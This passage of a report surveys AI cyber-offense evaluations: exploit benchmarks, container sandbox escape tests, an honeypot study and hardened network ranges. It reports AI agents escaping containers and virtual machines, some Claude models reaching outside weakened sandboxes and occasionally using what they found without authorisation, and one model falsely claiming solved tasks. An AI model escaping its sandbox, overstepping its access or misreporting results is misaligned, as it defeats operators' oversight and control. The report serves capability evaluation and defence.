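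Researchers labelled 58 logs by hand, and a judge running GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58. A judge running Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, and both times it was wrong, it credited an exploit that had used some other flaw. Only the Claude judge graded Mythos Preview's runs, so the total of 157 may be slightly too high.

Some failures had little to do with skill. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. According to its logs, Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, even with the outer filters removed.

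With defences on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. Part of the drop may be due to chance, since a repeated attempt can fail even under identical conditions. Still, the defences clearly stop most of these exploits. The surviving exploits are notable because generations of security engineers designed the defences to prevent them.

By September 2026, the best score had more than doubled, from 17.5% (Mythos Preview's original 157 successes) to 42.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the higher score for the model of that name and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's best result in the same comparison is 30.4%, from the version of Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. The increase is partly due to extra time, because the original runs stopped after two hours and OpenAI ran its own models without even the six-hour limit. OpenAI says removing that limit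 made little difference.

A perfect score on ExploitGym is probably impossible. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that an estimated 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way with defences off. If OpenAI ran the test with defences off, Astra succeeded on roughly 61–71% of the exploitable flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that agents were running ExploitGym in the Hugging Face incident.

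### ExploitBench

A failed ExploitGym task doesn't show whether the agent was one step from success or never got started. *ExploitBench* gives partial credit instead. It contains 41 flaws in V8, all reported in 2024 or later, and splits the work of exploiting each one into 16 separately checked abilities. These fall into five tiers, from running the faulty code to taking full control. A "flag" in this benchmark is a mark for one ability, not a hidden string.

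For each tier, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model showed at least one of that tier's abilities. It lists the top tier's two abilities separately.

| Tier | What the agent shows it can do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the code that contains the flaw | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | Control memory inside V8's fenced-off area | 35 | 13 | 0 |
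| 2 | Locate, read or change memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Redirect the running program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Run code of its own choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test would have given both GPT-5.5 and the much weaker Haiku 4.5 a score of zero. The ladder shows that GPT-5.5 could often gain control inside the fenced-off area but rarely get out. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when the researchers used OpenAI's Codex program instead of their standard one. No other publicly available model did so on any flaw.

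ExploitBench grades exploits without an AI judge. To check whether an agent has triggered a flaw, the grader runs the same input on the faulty and repaired versions of V8 and compares the results. To check whether the agent can read memory, the grader puts a random value in a new place, and the exploit has to find it. The grader repeats the test three times with the memory rearranged, and the exploit has to pass every time. Agents submitted 429 exploits that contained fixed memory addresses, and these earned no credit from the memory checks because the data was no longer at those addresses.

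ExploitBench keeps every defence on, gives the agent the patch that repaired the flaw, and combines three attempts of up to 300 turns in its headline results. A turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. These choices make its scores hard to compare with ExploitGym's. Mythos Preview took full control on 44% of ExploitBench's flaws, but with defences on it succeeded on only 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 tasks, or 9%. ExploitBench's flaws were easier in one respect, because they were already known or strongly suspected to be exploitable when they were chosen, according to Epoch AI.

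The agents got stuck at different stages. Four of the nine models could trigger flaws but seldom gained control over memory. Another four gained control inside the fenced-off area but almost never got beyond it. Once outside, Mythos Preview usually reached the top level, doing so on 18 of 21 flaws. Most stuck runs had turns left, so the paper attributes the weaker models' failures to a lack of reasoning ability rather than time. That seems right for these models, though giving GPT-5.5 a different program got it one step further.

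### A perfect score and a set of newer flaws

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score doesn't show whether Astra is barely able to solve the benchmark or far more capable than it requires. OpenAI also doubted that the score was reliable, because of possible contamination.

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data included its tasks, their solutions, or material similar enough to reveal the solutions. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out, and its score will overstate how well it would do on new tasks. Flaws in V8 are widely discussed in public, and once Google repairs one, people can study the patch and publish explanations or working exploits. ExploitBench also released its code and the logs of all the public models' runs in May 2026, so later models could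 have been trained on those too.

The random values and shifting addresses stop an agent from pasting in an old exploit, but it can still remember the idea behind one. ExploitBench reports that agents' logs showed them drawing on general techniques for particular kinds of flaw, as a human specialist would, and not reproducing known exploits word for word, though it doesn't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

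OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, which were less likely to be in the training data. Both OpenAI documents report that Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark, and OpenAI lists the scores on the newer set beside that result.

| | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 20 |
| Target | V8 | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
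| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Astra may have scored lower on the newer test for reasons other than having memorised most of ExploitBench, because the two sets differ in other ways. OpenAI warns that some of the newer flaws may not allow an agent to run its own code, so even a perfect agent might score below 100%. The newer test also includes official releases of Chrome. It contains 20 flaws, so a few unusually hard ones would noticeably lower the score.

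Sol's drop is even harder to interpret. OpenAI calls the model's 5.5% score an artefact of the 300-turn limit and says it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. The two sets may also be scored differently. According to Epoch AI, the public ExploitBench leaderboard reports the average share of 16 abilities that a model demonstrates. The newer set counts only whether the agent ran its own code. If OpenAI used the leaderboard's method for Sol's 78.5%, that figure includes partial credit that wasn't available on the newer set. This doesn't affect Astra's 100%, because a model can average 100% only by demonstrating all 16 abilities every time.

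To measure contamination, an evaluator would need old and new flaws of similar difficulty, with the same targets, limits and scoring. OpenAI's comparison can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of harder tasks. But Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol on the new flaws, even by the figure more favourable to Sol, so its lead doesn't depend on the old ones.

During the newer test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had publicly reported. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes other unknown flaws that the model found in real products. Such discoveries are better evidence of skill than any score on known flaws, because public training data can't have contained the answers.

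### How much this says about chaining

AISI points out that even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test particular skills in isolation. A hard task may well require the agent to combine two or three weaknesses, but the published results don't record how many flaws each solution used or how severe they were. A success rate of 71.4% therefore doesn't show how often the agent chained flaws together.

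The exploit benchmarks are less relevant to whether agents can combine minor flaws, because they are designed around serious ones. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw in ExploitBench, and ExploitGym counts a success only when the agent runs unauthorised code. The evaluator also assigns the agent a single flaw, so the agent doesn't have to choose which flaws to combine or in what order.

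Both papers describe exploitation as many linked steps, but the steps usually exploit a single flaw. In one ExploitGym run, GPT-5.4 received an input that caused an error only in a developer version of V8. It worked out how to use the same flaw in the ordinary version to read memory it shouldn't, extended this until it could read the program's memory freely, and then ran its own code. The exploit failed when the researchers turned the defences back on. In this report's terms, GPT-5.4 exploited one serious flaw in several stages, and repairing that flaw would have stopped it.

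ExploitBench's partial credit can also suggest that an agent has combined abilities it has only shown separately. An agent keeps credit for every ability it demonstrates during a run, even if a later exploit doesn't demonstrate it. It could therefore earn credit for reading memory with one exploit and changing memory with another, without ever using the two together. An agent has shown that it can combine them only if it runs its own code.

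The closest thing to chaining in these results is Astra's use of the two unknown flaws, which OpenAI describes as part of an exploit chain. Astra evidently looked beyond its assigned flaw and found others that helped. OpenAI doesn't say how severe the two flaws were or whether Astra would have failed without them, so it's unclear whether this was a combination of minor flaws.

Irregular's tests of GPT-5.5 allow a rough comparison between isolated and combined work. According to OpenAI, the model succeeded in 92% of attempts at isolated tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, and in 26% on CyScenarioBench, whose scenarios require long sequences of decisions. Failures on individual steps could produce a gap this large even if connecting the steps added no difficulty. An agent with a 92% chance at each of 16 independent steps would complete all of them about 26% of the time. OpenAI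 doesn't say how many steps the scenarios have, and they may need skills that the isolated tasks don't test, so the two percentages can't show how much of the gap comes from connecting the steps.

High scores on single tasks could still help explain a failed chain, as long as the tasks resemble the steps in the chain. ExploitBench would be a poor choice for the three-flaw example, which involves a directory, a login service and a file store but no memory error. A model with a perfect score on V8 could still overlook that the login service requires the account name it found in the directory.

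## Tests of escape from a container

ExploitGym and ExploitBench test whether an agent can take control of a target program, but not whether it can leave the environment it runs in. To test escape, an evaluator puts the agent inside a boundary and the flag outside it. The main public test of this kind is SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI announced in March 2026. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. The sandboxes in this benchmark are containers.

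The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) groups SandboxEscapeBench with five other papers, but related benchmarks can measure quite different things. RedCode tests whether agents will write or run code already known to be risky, and SandboxEval checks for leaks in the testing software itself.

### Containers and virtual machines

A program in a container has its own view of the operating system and should be able to see and affect only itself. A container starts from an image, a package holding the program and the libraries it needs (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*). It relies on the kernel of its host, the machine it runs on, for everything else. All the containers on one host therefore share a kernel.

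A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An intruder who takes over the kernel from inside a container has taken over the host, while one who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses and defences, notes that a kernel typically has more points of attack than a hypervisor, and that containers are generally considered the weaker form of isolation. However, containers use fewer resources, and an operator who wants both kinds of protection can run them inside a virtual machine.

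Agents run in sandboxes because they execute a lot of code that nobody has read. If people have to approve each action instead, they stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of permission requests. Anthropic uses a container whose files last for one session for code that Claude runs in its chat service. It built the first version of Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office work, around a full virtual machine.

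A container holds an agent only if whoever set it up made no serious mistake. Common mistakes include giving the container rights it doesn't need and giving it access to the program that manages containers. A developer in a hurry can easily do either by accident, and may well do so on purpose to get other software working.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes 18 tasks across three layers of software. Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across several machines. Eight concern the engine and runtime, which create and run containers on one machine, and six concern the host and its kernel. Eight of the 18 tasks rely on mistakes in the container's configuration, and the other ten on published software flaws, the newest from 2024.

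The agent starts with a command line inside the container. The container runs in a virtual machine, and the flag is in a file on that machine, outside the container. An agent that reads the flag has escaped from the container but is still inside the virtual machine, so it has not reached any real system. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, the paper behind the benchmark, describes the virtual machine as having no known vulnerabilities.

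The nested design lets researchers watch a complete escape without putting other systems at risk, if the outer layer holds. That was a fair assumption when AISI built the benchmark, but in August 2026 Dinaburg counted three escapes from a virtual machine by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*), so an outer virtual machine is no longer a sure barrier. A configuration mistake can also leave a test connected to the internet, as in the four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

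SandboxEscapeBench tests whether agents can escape a container when told to, not whether they would try to on their own. The instructions tell the agent that it is in a container, that its goal is to get out, and where on the host to find the flag. They also tell it that it is working for an ethical security company and has permission to do whatever the challenge requires.

A security expert rated the difficulty of each task from 1, for an obvious configuration mistake, to 5, for kernel exploits and sophisticated runtime flaws. A professional who knows the field should need less than ten minutes at level 1 and one to two hours at level 5. These tasks are short compared with the longest in AISI's capture-the-flag suite.

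Two more experts then rated all 18 tasks without seeing the first expert's ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is good for a five-point scale. Most of the disagreements were over tasks that the first expert had rated 3 or above, and the third expert gave a 5 to two tasks that the first had rated 3.

### First results

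The researchers first tested nine models, with five attempts per task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Both escaped in every completed attempt at levels 1 and 2 and in 41% of attempts at level 3. Overall, GPT-5 escaped in 49% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 52%, which is too close to say which was better. Smaller models escaped much less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18% and GPT-5 nano at 10%.

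The 41% comes entirely from three of the seven level 3 tasks, the same three for both models. Each model escaped in 14 of 15 attempts at those tasks and never at the other four. A model with moderate general skill at escaping containers would probably have had some successes spread across all seven. Both models seem instead to have known certain techniques well and either could not use the others or did not think of them.

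AISI's announcement says that no model solved the hardest tasks. The paper's full results also show no success at level 4, but they list two successes in five attempts for Opus 4.5 on one level 5 task. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Opus 4.5 found an unintended route through that task, so its two successes may not have involved the flaw the task was meant to test.

In separate runs, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which flaw or kind of flaw to look for. Opus roughly doubled its success on hard tasks with these hints, so much of its difficulty had been in finding the flaw. The hints sped up GPT-5's early progress but made little difference once it had used more than about 100,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings when it searched without hints, and that a hint cut this learning short.

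Some low scores reflect unwillingness more than lack of skill. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of attempts, far less often than the older GPT-5. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but unwillingness is a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop. The logs show that GPT-5.2 stopped trying before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts. About 46% of all its attempts contained some language of refusal, usually a demand for authorisation. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that it can't escape.

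### Results for newer models

Soon after releasing the benchmark, the researchers tested newer models and added the results to the paper. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each model escaped, for four of the newer models and the two best models from the first round.

| Level (tasks) | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
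| 1 (3) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 (3) | 100 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 (7) | 41 | 41 | 66 | 69 | 71 | 86 |
| 4 (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 (3) | 0 | 14 | 47 | 33 | 47 | 87 |
| All (18) | 49 | 52 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 84 |

Mythos Preview solved each of the 18 tasks at least once, while Opus 4.5 had solved ten. The researchers conclude that Mythos Preview saturates the public benchmark. Part of the gap between the generations is due to budget, since the newer models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times as many as the older ones. The budget seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the researchers did not rerun the older models to find out.

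Mythos Preview still failed 14 of its 90 attempts. In all 14, the agent crashed the test environment while trying to get out and could do nothing more. Crashes also ended about half to two-thirds of the other new models' failed attempts. Some crashes brought down the whole virtual machine, and others brought down only the container or the software managing it.

The researchers count a crash as a failure, reasoning that in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. This is the right choice for estimating how dangerous an agent is to an attentive operator. It measures skill less well, because an agent that crashes the machine with a nearly working exploit scores the same as one with no idea what to do. A more careful agent might have scored higher with the same knowledge.

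Crashes may also explain why Mythos Preview did much worse at level 4 than at level 5. Level 4 has only two tasks, but chance is unlikely to produce a difference as large as 3 successes in 10 attempts against 13 in 15. The experts' difficulty ratings don't explain it either, since the second expert rated both tasks 3 and the third rated one of them 3. Either these tasks are unusually easy to crash or they are hard for agents in a way the experts didn't foresee.

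### Unintended routes and other checks

As in other capture-the-flag tasks, an attempt succeeds only if the agent submits the correct flag. This rule mattered with DeepSeek-R1, which submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt and claimed to have solved the task in 87% of its failures. However, the flag in one published log is a short English phrase rather than a long random string. If the public tasks still use it, a later model could have learned it in training and submit it without escaping. AISI avoids this problem by keeping a private set of tasks for its own tests, but outsiders can't check those results.

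The researchers compared successful runs with a reference solution to see whether the agent had taken the expected route. They also used a program to check that every model in a round had the same instructions and budget, and had an AI judge read the logs for refusals, false claims and cases where the agent gave up early. The judge declined to assess some of the logs, particularly those with exploits it considered harmful, which left the review least complete for some of the runs where it was most needed.

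During development, agents found four unintended routes to the flag, and the researchers closed all four. An agent that uses a route the designers overlooked has still escaped, and real sandboxes have such routes too, so these findings should not be dismissed as cheating or mere bugs in the test. Security specialists made these mistakes, which is some evidence that ordinary developers will make them too.

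Unintended routes spoil the comparison between tasks. If an agent finds an easier route than the difficult kernel flaw it was meant to exploit, its success still counts as level 5, although the route it used deserved a lower rating. A task built on an old version of a program is especially likely to have unintended routes, because it includes all of that version's other flaws. ExploitGym gives no credit for exploiting a flaw other than the intended one. SandboxEscapeBench gives credit for the flag and relies on its designers to close the other routes, so its reliability depends on how well they search for them. In a test of combining minor flaws, scoring by the flag alone could credit an agent with a chain it never used.

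### Escape without much combination

SandboxEscapeBench measures escape more directly than any of the tests in the previous section, but it is much weaker evidence about whether agents can combine minor flaws. The designers put a known weakness in each task, and in many tasks that weakness alone is enough for the agent to escape. According to AISI, every successful escape in the first round used a weakness that was already public.

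The benchmark also doesn't identify which of the weaknesses are minor. Like PACEbench, it rates difficulty rather than severity. For example, a container with every available privilege is a level 1 task. The paper cites severity scores for three of the published flaws (5.5, 7.8 and 8.8), and only the first is in the medium band.

A few tasks require two weaknesses together. In one level 2 task, programs running on the host are visible from the container, which also has the right to inspect them, and the escape requires both settings. All four of the newer models in the table solved it every time, as did GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in the study. Security guides have described this combination for years, so an agent can succeed by remembering it, without working out that the two settings can be combined.

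One of the level 4 tasks is closer to a real chain. A networking flaw lets the agent reach a service on the host that should be out of reach, and a flaw in that service lets it run commands there. On the intended route, fixing either flaw would block the escape. Only Mythos Preview solved this task, in two of five attempts, and its three failures were crashes. The difficulty may lie in exploiting one of the flaws rather than in linking them, since the researchers didn't test the two separately. The second flaw is also a poor example of a minor one, because it gives the agent control of part of the host.

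The agents also had easier conditions than an attacker would usually face, because they knew that there was something to find and no defender was watching for suspicious behaviour. The researchers warn against reading the scores as the chance of a successful attack on a defended system. They add that their agent program was fairly simple, and that better tools, such as web search or a lasting memory, might raise the scores.

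*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) examines whether agents doing ordinary work are inclined to escape without being told to. Siren, Anthropic's test, gives a model a routine job in a weakened sandbox and leaves something useful outside. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), says that Siren uses 26 such sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, in more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a hardened outer sandbox like AISI's.

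Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of the scenarios. In only 0.6% to 1.6% did they go on to use what they found there without reasonable authorisation. The scenarios are deliberately tempting, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. The results still make it harder to assume that an agent will stay in a weak container just because nobody has asked it to leave. However, Siren weakens the sandboxes on purpose, so an agent that gets out through one of these weaknesses hasn't shown that it could combine several smaller flaws to escape.

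## Simulated company networks

An agent in SandboxEscapeBench has one boundary to cross, and one or two weaknesses are usually enough. An intruder in a company network may have to pass through several machines before reaching anything valuable. Evaluators test whether agents can do this in simulated networks called cyber ranges. Completing a range isn't an escape, but an agent that escaped its sandbox into a real company's network would face much the same problem.

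### What a range adds to separate tasks

According to AISI, real attacks link dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network, and take human experts hours, days or weeks. A range reproduces some of this. The agent can usually contact only a few machines at the start. Each machine it takes over may let it contact others, or may contain information about them, such as a password or a list of addresses.

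The agent therefore has to keep track of which machines it controls, what rights it has on each, and which passwords it has tried where. A credential it finds early may be useless until much later, when it reaches a machine that accepts it. The network can also change during the run. Liu, Dai and colleagues restart machines from time to time in some of AgentCyberRange's company networks, so an agent loses its access unless it has prepared a way back in.

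Ranges also contain many machines that are dead ends. An agent that won't give up on one of them can use up its whole budget there, but an agent that gives up too easily can miss the only way forward. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent can assume that its target has a flaw, so it makes sense to keep trying.

A mistake also does more damage in a range than in a set of separate tasks, because an agent that gets stuck halfway through never reaches the remaining steps. A small increase in the chance of passing each step can therefore double how often an agent finishes a long range. Suppose a network takes 32 equally hard steps, and the agent has a 96.3% chance of getting past each one. It will finish about 30% of its runs, since 0.963³² ≈ 0.30. If the chance rises to 98.4%, it will finish about 60%.

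### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. SpecterOps, a security company that sells ranges for testing AI, helped design and build AISI's early ranges, according to an AISI statement in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In an AISI chart reproduced by The Decoder, full takeover is the ninth milestone. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI planted a path for it to find.

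In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16 steps and no completions. Both could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs it completed. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average. This would fit a range with a few very hard steps around the middle and easier ones after them, though the averages alone can't confirm it.

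Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the equipment that runs machinery in a factory or power plant. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the attempt didn't test its ability to attack industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI reported on GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview:

| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
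|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The news site gentic.news had earlier reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI may have repeated or rescored a run, and a difference of one completion matters little. With ten attempts per model, chance could also explain much of the difference between 3 and 6 completions. The completions of Cooling Tower are clearer evidence of progress, since no model had completed it before.

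AISI concluded from the first results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. The two ranges had no active defenders and few of the security tools that companies normally use, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms.

The results also don't show how many flaws an agent combined, because AISI counts steps. Many steps through a network as weak as The Last Ones could be ordinary logins or searches for information. An agent that completes all 32 steps has shown that it can carry information from one machine to the next over a long run, which chaining requires, but it may have done so without combining minor flaws.

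### AgentCyberRange

AgentCyberRange measures how much of a network an agent takes over, whereas AISI reports how often an agent completes its ranges. Six security specialists, each with more than five years' experience, helped build it. Its eight company networks contain 156 internal machines, with 15 to 23 in each network. Of these, 43 lie on the paths that the designers planted, between three and six per network, and the other 113 are decoys. The designers also restricted which machines can contact which, so an agent can't scan the whole network from its entry point.

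A program checks whether the agent left a marker on each machine it was supposed to take over, so an agent can get credit for taking over part of a network. On some machines, the marker has to be in a place that only an administrator can write to.

Each system had three attempts per network, each limited to 500 actions and two hours. The table shows the results without hints in two ways: averaged over the three attempts, and counting every target the system took in at least one attempt.

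| System | Average attempt | At least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max in Qwen Code | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 in Claude Code | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 in Kimi Code | 5.7% | 12.2% |

These percentages fit a total of 41 targets, close to the 43 machines on the planted paths. If that total is right, GPT-5.5 took about 13 targets in an average attempt and 19 (46.3%) with the more concrete hints, which is still less than half. The 31.7% on this benchmark isn't comparable to 3 completions out of 10 on The Last Ones, because an agent can take a third of the targets without finishing any network.

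Claude Opus 4.7's score is less reliable than the others because the researchers left out 12 runs in which it refused to continue on safety grounds. Eight networks with three attempts each make only 24 runs, so its score may be based on as few as half of them.

Results also varied a lot between attempts. In one network, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable messaging service with a ready-made tool and failed. In another attempt, it wrote its own exploit for the same service and eventually took over the machine. The agent evidently had the skill both times but used it only once. A real intruder who could start again would benefit from the better attempt.

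The researchers read the failed runs and identified two main problems. Agents spent many actions on machines with no usable weakness, when an experienced tester would have moved on to a more promising machine. They were also poor at gathering information and using it to continue the attack.

One failed task shows the second problem well. Its planted path has four stages:

1. The agent takes over the server that runs the company's internal wiki.
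2. It finds login details there for the system that stores the company's source code.
3. It reads the source code of another application.
4. It discovers a flaw in that application and uses it to take over another machine.

The agents completed the first stage but missed the rest of the path because they never searched the wiki thoroughly for passwords and other internal information, even though they already controlled the machine that held what they needed. Peng and colleagues found a similar problem in their web exercise, where agents often found every flaw but failed to combine them. Here, the agents didn't even find the information that connects one stage to the next.

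The first and last stages of the path both use flaws that give an attacker control of a machine, so the path isn't a chain of minor flaws. The two stages between them need only a password and patient reading. An agent skilled at exploiting flaws could therefore still fail this task through carelessness.

The two-hour limit probably also kept scores down. GPT-5.5 averaged 85 minutes per network, and newer agents have kept making progress for much longer than that. All six systems date from mid-2026 or earlier, so their scores are already a poor guide to what the best agents can do.

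### Zero Energy

In April 2026, AISI warned that ranges without defences would no longer be hard enough to tell the best models apart. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack path. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a route through a company network that specialists designed with likely attacks in mind.

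The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The network has three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, one each for general business, network management and research. Its protections include a machine reserved for administrators' most sensitive work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that guards individual machines against attack.

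The agent started on its own machine, connected to the network but without an account there. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research group and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the agent only this goal and kept internet access off throughout, so the agent couldn't look anything up.

AISI tested three OpenAI models, including a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra:

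| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that reached the goal | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | none |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated fault in the test's infrastructure ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The run therefore counts neither for nor against the model.

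GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long, though some headlines said that the model needed five hours. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives both figures and adds that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Other reports compared the five hours with the five months, but as Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with building one. It would be fairer to compare the model with human attackers on the same network.

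AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer than it did. In April, the best model finished a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra could finish a hardened one every time, for less than the cost of hiring a specialist for a day. It took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra.

A larger token budget doesn't seem to explain the improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, while Mythos Preview failed most of its attempts at The Last Ones, an easier range, even though AISI allowed it 100 million. The comparison is rough because different models use tokens differently.

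GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Irregular, a second evaluator, found a large but less extreme gap between models. It reports that average success on CyScenarioBench, its benchmark of long attacks, rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. When a network counts only a finished attack as a success, a difference in skill can appear as one model always succeeding and another always failing.

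How the agents worked also surprised AISI. Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses about how its services worked, running experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. They used knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI hadn't seen agents work this way in its earlier ranges, where known techniques had been enough.

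AISI also says that the agents "combined what they learned across systems", which is the part of its description most relevant to chaining. Agents lacked this ability in the AgentCyberRange task they failed. But an agent can combine what it knows about several systems to exploit a single serious flaw, so the description doesn't show that the Astra models chained minor ones.

### The limits of the Zero Energy result

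AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so the success rates don't apply to the versions OpenAI offers to the public. AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. That rating is a judgement about what the models can do without safeguards.

The network also had no people or AI system watching for intruders and responding to them, though its machines ran security software. A typical run lasted 15 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days for GPT-6 Astra, which would have given a good security team a fair amount of time to notice something. The test therefore can't show whether an agent would have got through before someone stopped it.

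AISI also had to turn off a set of Windows features that use virtualisation to keep sensitive data, including login secrets, apart from the rest of the system. These features didn't work well in the range, whose machines were themselves virtual. The agents' goal was to obtain a login secret, so this may well have made their work easier. The machines also ran software from before September 2026, so they lacked the latest security fixes when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as many real companies' machines do.

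Other differences could make Zero Energy easier or harder to attack than a real company's network. It is small and has no cloud services, although most organisations now rely on cloud systems to manage logins and security. It also has no real users and no old, half-forgotten software. A larger, messier network would offer an intruder more ways in, because people make mistakes and old programs have flaws, but it would also contain more dead ends. Tests on Zero Energy can't show which effect would be stronger.

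A run counted as a success once the agent had recovered the administrator's password data. A real attacker would usually want to go further, such as by copying research without anyone noticing. Administrative control makes this much easier, but AISI didn't test whether the models could do it.

The most serious problem was an error in the configuration of the range's router, which let the agents make connections that appeared to come from inside the network. AISI had meant them to break into the network's outward-facing machines first, but they could reach protected internal services without taking over any of those machines. The agents still had no accounts, but AISI says they in effect started from a foothold.

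This most weakens any conclusion about breaking in from outside. Neither model had to do that, so the runs can't show that either would have succeeded. They do show that an agent able to contact the internal services, but with no account, could take control of the most sensitive part of a hardened network. That was most of what AISI wanted to know, because an attacker can often get a foothold by deceiving an employee, and an agent already working inside a company starts with one.

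The router error may also have been part of the attack chain. The agents had to make their connections look internal to benefit from it, which seems more like exploiting a flaw than starting with extra access. On this reading, the error gave them access to services they could attack next. AISI more cautiously treats it as a change in the starting position, but a reviewer going through the runs step by step could reasonably count it as the first flaw in the chain.

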